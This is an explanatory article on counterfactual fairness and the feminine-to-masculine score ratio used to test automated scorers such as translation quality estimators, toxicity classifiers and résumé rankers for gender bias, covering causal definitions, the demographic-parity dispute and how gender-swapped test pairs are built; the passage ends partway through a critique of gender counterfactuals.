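# Counterfactual fairness and the ratio of scores under gender swaps in automated scorers

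## Automated scorers, gender pairs and the score ratio

An automated scorer is a model or program that assigns a number to an item, such as a translation, an online comment, an exam answer or a résumé. This score often determines what happens to the item, so researchers want to know whether it depends on gender. In one test, they score two versions of an item that should differ only in gender, then divide the feminine version's score by the masculine version's. Studies that use this ratio treat 1 as ideal. They appeal to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Under this definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group.

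### What scorers decide

Organisations use automated scorers when there are too many items for people to judge. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system at Google. Human raters judge whether a small sample of the items on a service break its policy, and a model learns to predict the raters' average score. The service then acts against every item whose predicted score passes a threshold. Each item belongs to a user, so a wrong prediction can harm that user.

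Other scorers work similarly. A toxicity scorer estimates how abusive a comment is, and a website can remove comments above a certain score. A résumé scorer rates how well an applicant fits a job, and a recruiter may then read only the top-rated applications. An answer scorer grades a student's or chatbot's reply to a question, and the grade can become an exam mark or determine which replies a developer uses to train the next chatbot. A translation scorer rates how well a translation renders its source.

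Much of the work on gender ratios concerns quality estimation (QE) in translation, which means scoring a translation against its source without a human reference translation. The central study, *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024), tested eleven QE scorers. Each takes a source sentence and a translation and returns a number. Some are neural networks that learned from human ratings. One family of these, CometKiwi, returns a number between 0 for the worst possible translation and 1 for the best. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to score the translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). Zaranis and colleagues convert all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

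Developers use these scores to filter training data, throwing out sentence pairs that fall below a threshold. They also have a translation system produce many candidate translations of a sentence and keep the one that scores best; Zaranis and colleagues did this with 50 candidates per sentence. Competitions rely on automatic scores too. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from an annual contest between translation systems, averages the scores that several scorers give to each system's output. It notes that some participants had used one of those scorers as a reward in training, so their systems learned to produce what the scorer rated highly. A scorer that marks down feminine forms can therefore make them rarer in the training data and then again in the finished translations.

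### Grammatical gender and gender pairs

Languages differ in how much gender a sentence has to express. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) classes Turkish and Finnish as genderless and English as a natural-gender language. English marks a person's gender mainly on pronouns such as "she" and on a few nouns such as "waitress". Italian has grammatical gender, so every noun is masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives and many participles have to agree with it.

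The English sentence "The famous academic has arrived" doesn't indicate whether the academic is a man or a woman. Italian uses *accademico* for a man and *accademica* for a woman, and the article, adjective and participle change to match: *Il famoso accademico è arrivato* or *La famosa accademica è arrivata*. A translator can sometimes rephrase to avoid the choice, but otherwise has to pick a gender that the English doesn't specify. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, reports that this mismatch often leads translation systems to default to the masculine.

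A gender pair is two versions of one item that should differ only in the gender they express. A swap test scores both versions and compares the results. Zaranis and colleagues illustrate their swap test with an English sentence about a candidate of unspecified gender. Its two Italian translations form a gender pair and differ in a single word, which is *candidato* in one and *candidata* in the other. *GAMBIT+* contains a similar pair about a lecture on quantum mechanics, in which *il professore* becomes *la professoressa* and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

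Many of the pairs that Zaranis and colleagues use come from *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of Wikipedia sentences that mention one person by profession and contain no gendered words. Professional translators wrote a masculine and a feminine translation of each sentence. In one of the English sentences, a car runs over "the librarian", whose Spanish translation is either *el bibliotecario* or *la bibliotecaria*. The preceding sentence in the original article refers to the same person as "he". When that sentence is included, the source is gender-explicit and only *el bibliotecario* is correct. Zaranis and colleagues remove it when they want to compare two equally good translations, because the source is then gender-ambiguous and either form is correct.

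In another part of the dataset, the English changes too. Annotators rewrote a sentence about a man who "was educated" by monks, or a woman by nuns, so that each gender has its own source and its own correct translation. Swap tests outside translation usually resemble this second design because there is only one text to alter. The tester changes the name or pronouns in a comment or résumé and scores it again.

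### The F/M ratio

The F/M ratio summarises a swap test in one number:

F/M ratio = score of the feminine version ÷ score of the masculine version

Suppose a QE scorer gives the translation with *candidata* 0.80 and the translation with *candidato* 0.84. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.952, so the feminine version scores almost 5% lower for the same content. Equal scores would give a ratio of 1, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the feminine version scored higher.

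A single pair is weak evidence about a scorer, since a small fluctuation in either score could produce the gap. Zaranis and colleagues therefore average the ratio over a whole test set, separately for each target language, and test whether the average differs significantly from 1. For almost all the scorers and languages they tried, the masculine versions scored significantly higher. In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the same measure, judging their own method for reducing bias by how close it brings the ratio to 1. Filandrianos and colleagues also hold that an unbiased scorer should give the two versions equal or near-equal scores, but instead of using a ratio, they subtract one score from the other and express the difference as a percentage of the scorer's range.

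### Where the ideal of 1 comes from

Zaranis and colleagues built their measure from two lines of earlier work. They cite *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* by Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) for the requirement that the two scores should not differ. That paper draws on a survey of 146 papers about social bias in language technology and sorts the fairness measures it found into two kinds. Group measures compare a statistic across different sets of items, such as a model's accuracy on sentences with women's names and on sentences with men's names. Counterfactual measures compare versions of the same sentence, such as "I like Anna" and "I like Adam", and require the result to stay the same. Czarnowska and colleagues credit this requirement to Kusner and colleagues, whose own definition applies to people rather than sentences and uses causal inference.

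Zaranis and colleagues cite Beutel and colleagues, among others, as precedent for using a ratio, but that ratio measures something different. It is the false positive rate for one group of users, meaning the share of their acceptable items that the system wrongly flags, divided by the same rate for everyone else. For one group the result was 5.3. Beutel and colleagues say they reported relative figures because the measurements were sensitive, so their choice of a ratio reflected what a company was willing to publish. They do not argue that ratios measure unfairness better than differences do.

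An earlier feminine-to-masculine ratio appears in *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018), which tested programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The paper divided each program's F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) on sentences with feminine pronouns by its score on sentences with masculine ones. An older rule-based program scored 45.5 on the feminine sentences and 55.4 on the masculine ones, a ratio of 0.82.

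Czarnowska and colleagues call these two ratios outliers, since most measures of this type take a difference. Both are group measures, and none of the six counterfactual measures in their survey is a ratio. The F/M ratio of a swap test thus makes the same comparison as counterfactual measures but expresses it as a ratio, as these two group measures do.

The combination has an advantage over a group ratio. The feminine and masculine sentences of Webster and colleagues differ in content, and *The Gap on GAP* (2020) reports that the feminine ones are harder, with more candidate names and usually a greater distance between the pronoun and the right name. Weighting the examples to correct for this brought the ratios of several simple programs with no gender bias closer to 1. Members of a gender pair share their content, so such differences in difficulty largely disappear, and a gap between the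 scores is easier to attribute to gender. But neither strand of earlier work gives a reason to think that a scorer is fair just because it shows no gap.

### From a ratio of 1 to a fair scorer

Jang and colleagues use the ratio to evaluate fairness, and they read values closer to 1 as a sign of less gender preference. The step from equal scores to a fair scorer takes five premises:

1. The swap changes gender and nothing else that matters.
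2. Both versions deserve the same score.
3. The ratio registers any difference between the scores.
4. Equal scores come from sound judgement.
5. Equal scores lead to equal treatment.

If all five conditions hold, a ratio of 1 shows that the scorer is fair. Fewer conditions are needed to find bias. When the two versions of each pair deserve the same score, an average ratio clearly below 1 is evidence of bias, regardless of how the scorer produces its scores or how people use them.

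Whether the swap changes only gender depends on how carefully the pairs are built. Zaranis and colleagues allow changes only in the word for the person and the words that must agree with it. They reason that the two translations are equally good, so a scorer should not systematically prefer either one. This holds for the librarian as long as the source is silent about gender. If the source contains "he", *la bibliotecaria* is a mistake, and a good scorer should give it a lower score. For gender-explicit sources, Zaranis and colleagues therefore expect the correct form to score higher, and they count the cases where it does not.

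For a single pair, the ratio equals 1 exactly when the scores are equal. Published figures are averages, though, and an average can be 1 even when the scores in each pair differ, as with one pair at 0.95 and another at 1.05.

Sound judgement is harder to establish, because the ratio doesn't show how a scorer reached its scores. Zaranis and colleagues note that equal scores may reflect an unbiased assessment or a failure to detect the gender markers. Filandrianos and colleagues examined an extreme case, a scorer that used only the source text, not the translation, and so gave both members of every pair the same score. They left it out of their analysis.

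The last premise is about what people do with the scores. A résumé scorer might give an application the same score whether the name at the top is Anna or Adam, and an employer who used it could still shortlist few women. Real applications from women may differ from men's in ways that changing the name doesn't affect, such as a gap in employment after the birth of a child, and the scorer may give lower scores because of those differences.

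## What counterfactual fairness requires of a scorer

Under the definition of counterfactual fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed, a gender swap may have to change more than the name on a résumé. If being a woman led to an applicant's employment gap, the résumé she would have had as a man would not contain that gap, but changing only her name leaves it in. Working out what else would have been different requires a causal model.

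### Causal models

Kusner and colleagues use Judea Pearl's framework, in which a causal model has three parts. The observable variables are the recorded facts about a person: a protected attribute A, such as gender or race, and other features X. The background variables U are factors, such as talent or temperament, that influence the observable variables but are not caused by them. The structural equations give the value of each observable variable in terms of its direct causes, as in X = A + U. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine the values of the observable variables.

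An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. To set A to 0, the modeller replaces the equation that determines A with A = 0. The other equations stay the same, so the change spreads to the descendants of A, which are the variables that depend on A directly or through other variables. All other variables, the non-descendants, keep their values.

Finding out what would have happened to a particular person takes three steps:

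1. **Abduction:** infer the person's background variables from their recorded features.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for A with the other value of A.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the remaining variables from the altered equations and the inferred background variables.

Abduction is what keeps the comparison about one person. The talent or temperament inferred from the real record carries over into the imagined one.

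### The definition

Write Ŷ(a) for the score a person gets when A has the value a. In the notation of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, a scorer is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

for every score y, every combination of features x, and all values a and a′ of the protected attribute. Both sides start from the same evidence about the same person, who really has attribute a and features x. The left side gives the chance of score y as things are, and the right side gives the chance of that score had the person's attribute been a′.

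The formula uses probabilities because the record may not be enough to determine the background variables exactly. If it is, and the scorer involves no randomness, the formula requires only that the person get the same score in both worlds, so the ratio of the two scores is 1.

Counterfactual fairness has to hold for each individual. Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker rule that compares only the average prediction under each value of the protected attribute A. They rejected it because a scorer could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

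Lemma 1 of "Counterfactual Fairness" shows that a scorer is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A. The proof applies the three steps to any non-descendant W. Abduction yields the same background variables on both sides of the formula because the evidence is the same. Action changes only the equation for A, and W doesn't depend on A, so prediction returns the same W for either value of A. Any score computed from W is therefore the same too.

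Background variables are not descendants of A, so a scorer may use them if its designer can infer them. It may even use a descendant of A, provided that the effects of A on the score cancel out.

### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. The insurer can see a driver's race and car color but not their aggressiveness.

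Let A represent race, with A = 1 for members of this group and A = 0 for everyone else. Let U be aggressiveness, and let X = A + U be the strength of a driver's preference for red. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 then has X = 3. The scorer "X" rates this driver's risk by colour preference alone, and the scorer "X − A" subtracts A from that preference.

Flipping only the label changes A from 1 to 0 and leaves X at 3. The scorer X gives 3 both times. The scorer X − A gives 3 − 1 = 2 before the flip and 3 − 0 = 3 after it.

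The causal test recomputes X. Abduction gives U = 3 − 1 = 2, action sets A to 0, and prediction gives X = 0 + 2 = 2. The score from scorer X now falls from 3 to 2, while the score from scorer X − A stays at 2, since 2 − 0 = 2.

| Scorer | Actual score | Score after flipping only the label | Score in the causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 (pass) | 2 (fail) |
| X − A | 2 | 3 (fail) | 2 (pass) |

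Each scorer passes one test and fails the other. For scorer X, the ratio of the changed score to the actual score is a perfect 1 under the label flip but 0.67 under the causal test. For scorer X − A, the ratio is 1.5 under the label flip and 1 under the causal test.

The causal verdict fits the story better. Scorer X penalizes this driver for a taste in cars unrelated to accidents, while X − A recovers the driver's aggressiveness. The label flip goes wrong because a driver with A = 0 and X = 3 must have U = 3, so it compares the driver with a different, more aggressive person.

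Leaving race out of the inputs can therefore make a scorer less fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that in a linear version of this example, an ordinary regression that predicts accidents from X alone violates counterfactual fairness, while a regression on both X and A satisfies it. If accident risk equals U, fitting the second regression gives X − A.

However, that result depends on the causal structure. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records, and more police in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests, whoever lives there. Here X affects the outcome directly. If the outcome is U + X, a regression on X and A predicts 2 + 3 = 5 for a person with the values above and 2 + 2 = 4 for their counterfactual, so the same method fails.

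Descriptions of counterfactual fairness sometimes confuse the two tests. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the criterion as changing a person's demographic information while holding other attributes constant, which is the label flip. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that ignoring the connections between features in this way makes counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, an older criterion that doesn't involve causation.

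### Other fairness criteria

Kusner and colleagues contrast their definition with four others. Extending the insurance example to a whole population shows how the definitions differ. Suppose aggressiveness takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often in both racial groups, drivers at 2 and 3 later have accidents, and the insurer adds a surcharge for anyone who scores 3 or more.

**Fairness through unawareness** requires only that the scorer not use the protected attribute A. Scorer X passes and scorer X − A fails, the same results as in the label flip. A score computed without A cannot change when only A changes.

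**Individual fairness** requires a scorer to give similar people similar scores, so whether a scorer passes depends on what counts as similar. Scorer X passes if similar drivers are those with the same taste in cars, and X − A passes if they are those who are equally aggressive.

**Demographic parity** requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. Scorer X leads to a surcharge for two thirds of the drivers with A = 1 and one third of the others. Scorer X − A leads to a surcharge for one third of each group.

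**Equality of opportunity** makes a similar comparison, but only among people who have the outcome the scorer is meant to predict. Among drivers who go on to have accidents, scorer X flags all of those with A = 1 and half of the rest, while scorer X − A flags half of each group.

Counterfactual fairness agrees with the last two criteria here because the groups don't differ in aggressiveness and the accident records are accurate. In other settings they can disagree. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that admits equal shares of men and women but picks only the women who faced the fewest barriers. The university satisfies demographic parity but treats the other women unfairly. It could also meet equality of opportunity by favouring the qualified women who faced fewer barriers. Equality of opportunity also relies on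 the recorded outcomes. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, an arrest record doesn't reliably show who broke the law, and equal rates among people with arrest records don't correct for that.

Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome differs between groups. Counterfactual fairness also rules out a perfect predictor if the protected attribute causes the outcome. Kusner and colleagues accept this. They argue that if prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to default on loans, a lender should base its decisions on the part of default that group membership didn't cause, rather than on default itself.

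### Fairness without accuracy

Counterfactual fairness restricts the information a score can depend on but does not require the scorer to use that information well, so a useful scorer must meet a separate requirement for accuracy. Silva (2024) notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that flipping a coin gives a counterfactually fair predictor. A résumé scorer that gave every applicant 50 would also be counterfactually fair.

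Counterfactual fairness can make a scorer less accurate. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex. They assumed that race and sex affect all the grades and exam scores, which left no observed feature that a fair scorer could use directly. They therefore built two fair models from inferred background variables. One used an estimate of each student's knowledge, and the other used the part of each student's results that race and sex didn't predict. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. It rose to 0.918 for the fair model based on unexplained results and 0.929 for the one based on knowledge.

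When Kusner and colleagues changed race in their causal model, the predictions of the two unfair models shifted, but changing sex had little effect. They attribute the small effect of sex to its weak link with grades in the data. A scorer can thus look counterfactually fair with respect to gender because gender has little effect on its inputs, even if nothing in its design ensures fairness.

Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also discusses a more basic worry about trading accuracy for fairness. A fair scorer may help a student into a demanding course, but the student still faces the disadvantages that lowered the original prediction, and may fail. Silva argues that institutions should carry more of the burden of such failures, for example through public funds or easier transfers between courses. This makes the problem one of institutional policy, which a fairness criterion for scores can't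 settle.

### The dispute over demographic parity

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, and they offer a theorem for each direction of the equivalence. If the two were fully equivalent, testers could compare the score distributions of groups without a causal model.

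Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if background variables are independent of the protected attribute. A counterfactually fair score depends on these variables, so averaging over the members of each group gives the same distribution of scores.

For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the background variable, and define a new scorer that returns this variable. The variable has the same distribution in every group, as they require of a background variable, and changing A does not affect it, so the new scorer is counterfactually fair. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as established.

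Silva replies that, in general, neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other. Counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity in simple cases such as the red car. But under Lemma 1 a scorer can use any non-descendant of A, even one that correlates with A, and then the groups' scores can differ.

A scorer can treat counterfactual pairs alike and still treat groups differently. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited photographs of faces to change features such as beards and jawlines from one sex to the other. They then trained a classifier of blond hair to give each photograph and its edited version the same label. The share of pairs with different labels fell from 10.26% to 2.53%. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between the sexes in how often the classifier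 gave a label grew from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points.

Jung and colleagues trace this to attributes such as hair length, which correlates with sex in the photographs but isn't caused by a beard or jawline. The edits don't change hair length, so a classifier can rely on it and still pass the paired test. When they trained a classifier to rely less on such attributes, it did well on both measures.

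Silva's counterexample to the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness uses scores standardised within each group, so that both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve in each group, the two distributions are identical and demographic parity holds. Suppose someone in group 0 has a standardised score of 1.5. Their score in group 1 would depend on the correlation between each person's two possible scores, one as a member of each group. If the correlation is 1, they would also score 1.5 in group 1 and the scorer is counterfactually fair, but if it is 0.5, their expected score in group 1 is only 0.75 and the scorer is not counterfactually fair. No data can reveal this correlation, because nobody is observed in both groups.

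According to Silva, the proof wrongly treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their theorem covers the case where they can build the model they want. This concession undermines most of their claim, because a causal model built to make a scorer pass carries no information about what would have happened to the people scored.

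*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that predicts students' grades, where each student's underlying ability can be inferred from their coursework and gender. Under that model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability, meaning that men and women of the same ability must have the same distribution of scores. This is stricter than requiring equality between all men and all women.

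They demonstrate the difference with artificial data in which a feature rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other. A method that enforces ordinary demographic parity matches high values of the feature in one group with high values in the other, so it pairs the most able members of one group with the least able of the other. It removed the gap between the overall distributions but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. Their own method removed both but had larger prediction errors.

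### Who supplies the causal model

A counterfactual test is therefore only as reliable as the causal model behind it. Kusner and colleagues say that structural equations generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. As a practical consequence, two parties with different causal models can disagree about how far a decision violates counterfactual fairness (Álvarez, 2026, *Implementing Causal Perception*).

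Lemma 1 needs less information because it depends only on which features are descendants of the protected attribute. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that sorts features into definite descendants, possible descendants and definite non-descendants when the causal structure is only partly known. They show that if nothing in the model causes the protected attribute, counterfactual fairness can be achieved as though the whole structure were known. They also assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once. Even then, the scorer may have little information to use. Kusner and colleagues observe that many problems have few features, if any, that demographic attributes don't affect.

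### Permitting some effects of gender

Some people would object that not every effect of gender is unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Within departments, however, the rates did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

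Under the original definition, these admissions look unfair because a woman might have applied to a department that admitted more people if she had been a man. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case if no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the decision. The overall admission rates clearly violate demographic parity.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the problem and described a path-dependent version of their criterion. The modeller lists the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision and judges which are unfair. The test then changes the attribute but keeps every variable that isn't on an unfair path at its actual value. At Berkeley, the test would change an applicant's sex but keep the department she applied to. Bhadane and colleagues show that, again assuming no hidden factors, this criterion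 can be tested by checking whether sex and admission are independent within each department. The Berkeley data don't provide enough evidence to reject that independence.

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis, arguing that comparisons within departments can mislead if an unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such a factor.

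Tang and colleagues describe related criteria that sort the descendants of a protected attribute into "resolving variables", which carry effects the modeller considers legitimate, and "proxy variables", which carry effects the modeller considers unjustified. If every path counts as unfair, the path-specific criterion is equivalent to ordinary counterfactual fairness.

Data alone can't determine which causal paths from gender to a score are fair. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of course as the applicant's own, but someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from certain subjects could call the same path unfair. An employment gap after the birth of a child raises the same question. A résumé scorer may penalize the gap if the path through it is legitimate; otherwise, it has to give the applicant the score she would have received without the gap.

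Flipping the label is an appropriate test when the modeller accepts every indirect effect of the attribute A and objects only to a direct response to A itself. The path-specific test then changes A and holds all the other features fixed, which is what flipping the label does. By this standard, scorer X in the insurance example is fair and X − A is not. A tester who changes only the name on a résumé and expects a ratio of 1 is applying the same standard, which lets a scorer penalise the employment gap as long as it penalises Anna and Adam equally.

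## What a gender swap in a text changes

Research on language rarely starts from a causal model, because nobody has structural equations for how an applicant's choice of topics and writing style would differ if she had been a man. Testers instead edit the text and assume that the edit changes nothing that matters except gender.

### Substitution in place of a causal model

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave this practice a formal definition. They were working on toxicity scorers, one of which put the chance that a comment was toxic at 98% for "Some people are gay" and 2% for "Some people are straight". Let Φ(x) be the set of altered versions that a tester generates from a text x. A scorer f is counterfactually fair with respect to Φ, within a tolerance ε, if

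|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x). If ε is 0, every gender pair must have an F/M ratio of 1. The two comments above score 0.98 and 0.02, so that scorer fails for any ε below 0.96.

Φ replaces the causal model, and the tester decides what else changes along with gender by choosing Φ. Garg and colleagues tested a narrow version in which Φ swaps two identity words wherever they occur and changes nothing else. If the words are "he" and "she", "She said he was late" becomes "He said she was late". A text that contains neither word has no altered versions, so it passes automatically, even if another word, such as "nun", indicates gender.

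Garg and colleagues acknowledge that testing word swaps is more limited than general counterfactual fairness, and note that it implies a simple causal model of how texts come about. In effect, gender determines the identity words and nothing else in the text. If that were accurate, swapping the words would give the same result as abduction, action and prediction, because no other word would be a descendant of gender.

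Czarnowska and colleagues compare sets of variants instead of single texts. For each source sentence j, let Fⱼ be the set of its feminine versions and Mⱼ the set of its masculine versions. Written for two genders, their pairwise measure is

(1/n) × Σⱼ d(φ(Fⱼ), φ(Mⱼ))

where n is the number of source sentences, φ reduces a set of variants to a score, and d compares the two results. With the mean as φ and division as d, this becomes an average F/M ratio.

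Suppose a scorer gives "I like Anna" a score of 0.70, and gives the same sentence 0.74 with Mary and 0.72 with Liz. With Adam, Mark and Chris, the scores are 0.76, 0.74 and 0.75. The mean is 0.72 for the female names and 0.75 for the male names, so the ratio is 0.96. A tester who used only Anna and Adam would report 0.92, and one who used only Mary and Mark would report 1.

A ratio can compare only two groups. Czarnowska and colleagues also describe measures that compare all groups at once, such as the range of the groups' scores, and these can include nonbinary people.

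### A résumé with only the name changed

Suppose an applicant named Anna writes on her résumé that she captained a women's chess club and took two years off after having a child. Her phrasing is typical of women in her field. A résumé scorer gives her 70 points for her qualifications, then deducts 6 for the career gap, 2 for the word "women's" and 1 for the phrasing. Her name has no effect, so her score is 61.

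| Version | What changes | Score | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 61 | |
| Name swap | "Anna" becomes "Adam" | 61 | 1.00 |
| Swap of all explicit markers | "Women's chess club" also becomes "chess club" | 63 | 0.97 |
| Causal counterfactual | The gap also disappears and the phrasing changes | 70 | 0.87 |

The last row assumes that gender caused both the gap and the phrasing. If Anna would also have taken the two years off as a man, the gap stays, the counterfactual score is 64 and the ratio is 0.95. The name swap avoids this question because it doesn't change the gap, but it only tests whether the scorer responds to the name.

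The swap also creates an unusual applicant, a man who captained a women's chess club. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in audit studies, where researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the name. In a well-known example, researchers assigned names to résumés at random, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing the name can turn a résumé that is typical of one group into one that few or no members of the other group have. Whether this matters depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor who believes that a man with Anna's exact record deserves the same score can use the pair even if such men are rare.

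Translation pairs mostly avoid these difficulties. A sentence about a librarian of unknown gender doesn't mention a career gap or a women's club, so the first premise depends mostly on how well the pair is made.

### How testers make pairs

The simplest method is to swap words using a list that pairs "he" with "she" and "waiter" with "waitress". Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, describes how changing one word at a time causes errors. A sentence that begins "He and his friends" needs two changes, and a program that makes only one produces "She and his friends", which seems to be about two different people. Italian has more words that must agree in gender, so a program can miss more of them. Swaps can also produce implausible text. Lohia's example is a statue of Vishnu in a church. A sentence about a Catholic priest also becomes implausible when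 the priest is changed from a man to a woman.

Lohia changes related words together, then filters out unnatural results with a grammar checker and language models. But the method can also replace words that strongly influence the scorer with their opposites, turning "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman". This pair would be useless for testing the effect of gender, because race and manners change too.

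Some words have no exact counterpart. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, observe that people say "transgender athletes" for the minority and just "athletes" for everyone else, so a swap to "cisgender athletes" still alludes to transgender people. Similarly, if Anna's text says "women's chess club", the literal swap "men's chess club" is a less common phrase, and the more natural "chess club" drops the mention of gender.

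Names let a tester change a person's gender in a text without pronouns, but they carry other information. Gertrude, for example, suggests an older person than Kevin does, and other names suggest a social class or an ethnic group. If Gertrude's application scores lower, her apparent age could be the reason. Using sets of names helps only if the women's and men's names suggest similar ages, classes and ethnic groups on average. A tester can also compare names of the same gender. If replacing Gertrude with Emma changes the score as much as replacing Gertrude with Kevin, gender is probably not the main cause.

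Language models can make several coordinated changes at once. Fryer and colleagues compared four ways of removing references to a group from online comments: deleting words on a list, replacing those words, generating variations with a program called Polyjuice, and having Google's language model LaMDA rewrite the comment. Three team members rated the results, accepting a version if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same toxicity label and stayed close enough in meaning. For comments about Islam, 84.5% of replacements passed, compared with 62.3% of LaMDA's rewrites, 33.0% of deletions and 10.5% of Polyjuice's variations. For comments about Jewish, gay or transgender people, only 35% to 50% of replacements passed, but the team tested just 20 comments per group.

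The method also affected the size of the measured bias. Among the accepted versions, the score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, fell by an average of 0.08 after replacement, 0.15 after a LaMDA rewrite and 0.17 after deletion. The methods succeeded on different comments, which may explain part of the difference. Fryer and colleagues also suggest that the scorer may treat all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, and their replacement list turned Islam into Christianity, so the comment was still about religion. Swapping "he" and "she" has the same limitation, since a scorer that marks down any explicit gender would lower both scores.

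### Checking the pairs

Professional translators, such as those who wrote the pairs in MT-GenEval, can avoid many of these mistakes, but their work is slow and expensive. For GAMBIT+, Filandrianos and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, translate each text with the occupation in one gender, then asked it in a fresh session to change only the gender of the occupation. They discarded any text whose two versions were identical in even one language, which left 8,771 of the original 9,805. Identical versions would have received identical scores and made the scorers look less biased.

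A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then checked a 10% sample for differences other than gender. It classified 98.4% of the Portuguese pairs and 86.8% of the Icelandic pairs as differing only in gender, with the other nine languages in between. The researchers reviewed about 100 of the rejected pairs and found most of them sound. The model had often flagged words that had to change for grammatical agreement, so the true percentages are probably higher.

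Even a pair of translations with no mistakes can add something to the source by marking gender. The word for "professor" is the same in both Icelandic versions of the sentence about the lecture. The model marked gender by adding a title, so the versions begin with roughly "Mr Professor" and "Mrs Professor". The source has no title, so a QE scorer could reasonably mark both versions down, and any gap between their scores might come from the titles. In Russian, only the verb changes, from *prochital* to *prochitala*. Score gaps in GAMBIT+ tended to grow with the share of words that differed, so a larger gap in one language may partly reflect how many words have to change in that language.

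Mistakes distort the average F/M ratio most when they fall mainly on one gender. Suppose a tester always writes the masculine version first and edits it into the feminine one. Any missed agreement, such as *La famosa accademica è arrivato* with a masculine participle, then ends up in the feminine version, and a good scorer should penalise it. If 5% of pairs contain such a mistake and it lowers the score by 10%, a scorer with no gender bias will have an average F/M ratio of 0.995. With thousands of pairs, that could be a statistically significant difference from 1. Writing the feminine version first for half of the pairs would spread the mistakes more evenly.

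### The objection that gender cannot be switched

Some critics argue that even perfect editing would not help, because gender is not a separate trait that anyone can switch. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made the case about race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extended it to sex. Mossé and colleagues set out the argument about race as a series of premises. Adapted to gender, it runs roughly as follows:

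1. A counterfactual test for discrimination compares an actual case with one in which only gender is different.
2. This comparison makes sense only if gender can change while the other features, and the ways they affect one another, stay the same.
3. Gender is a social category, and many features that causal models treat as its effects are part of what it is.
4. Changing gender therefore changes those features, and changing those features alters what gender means.
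5. So the test cannot isolate an effect of gender.

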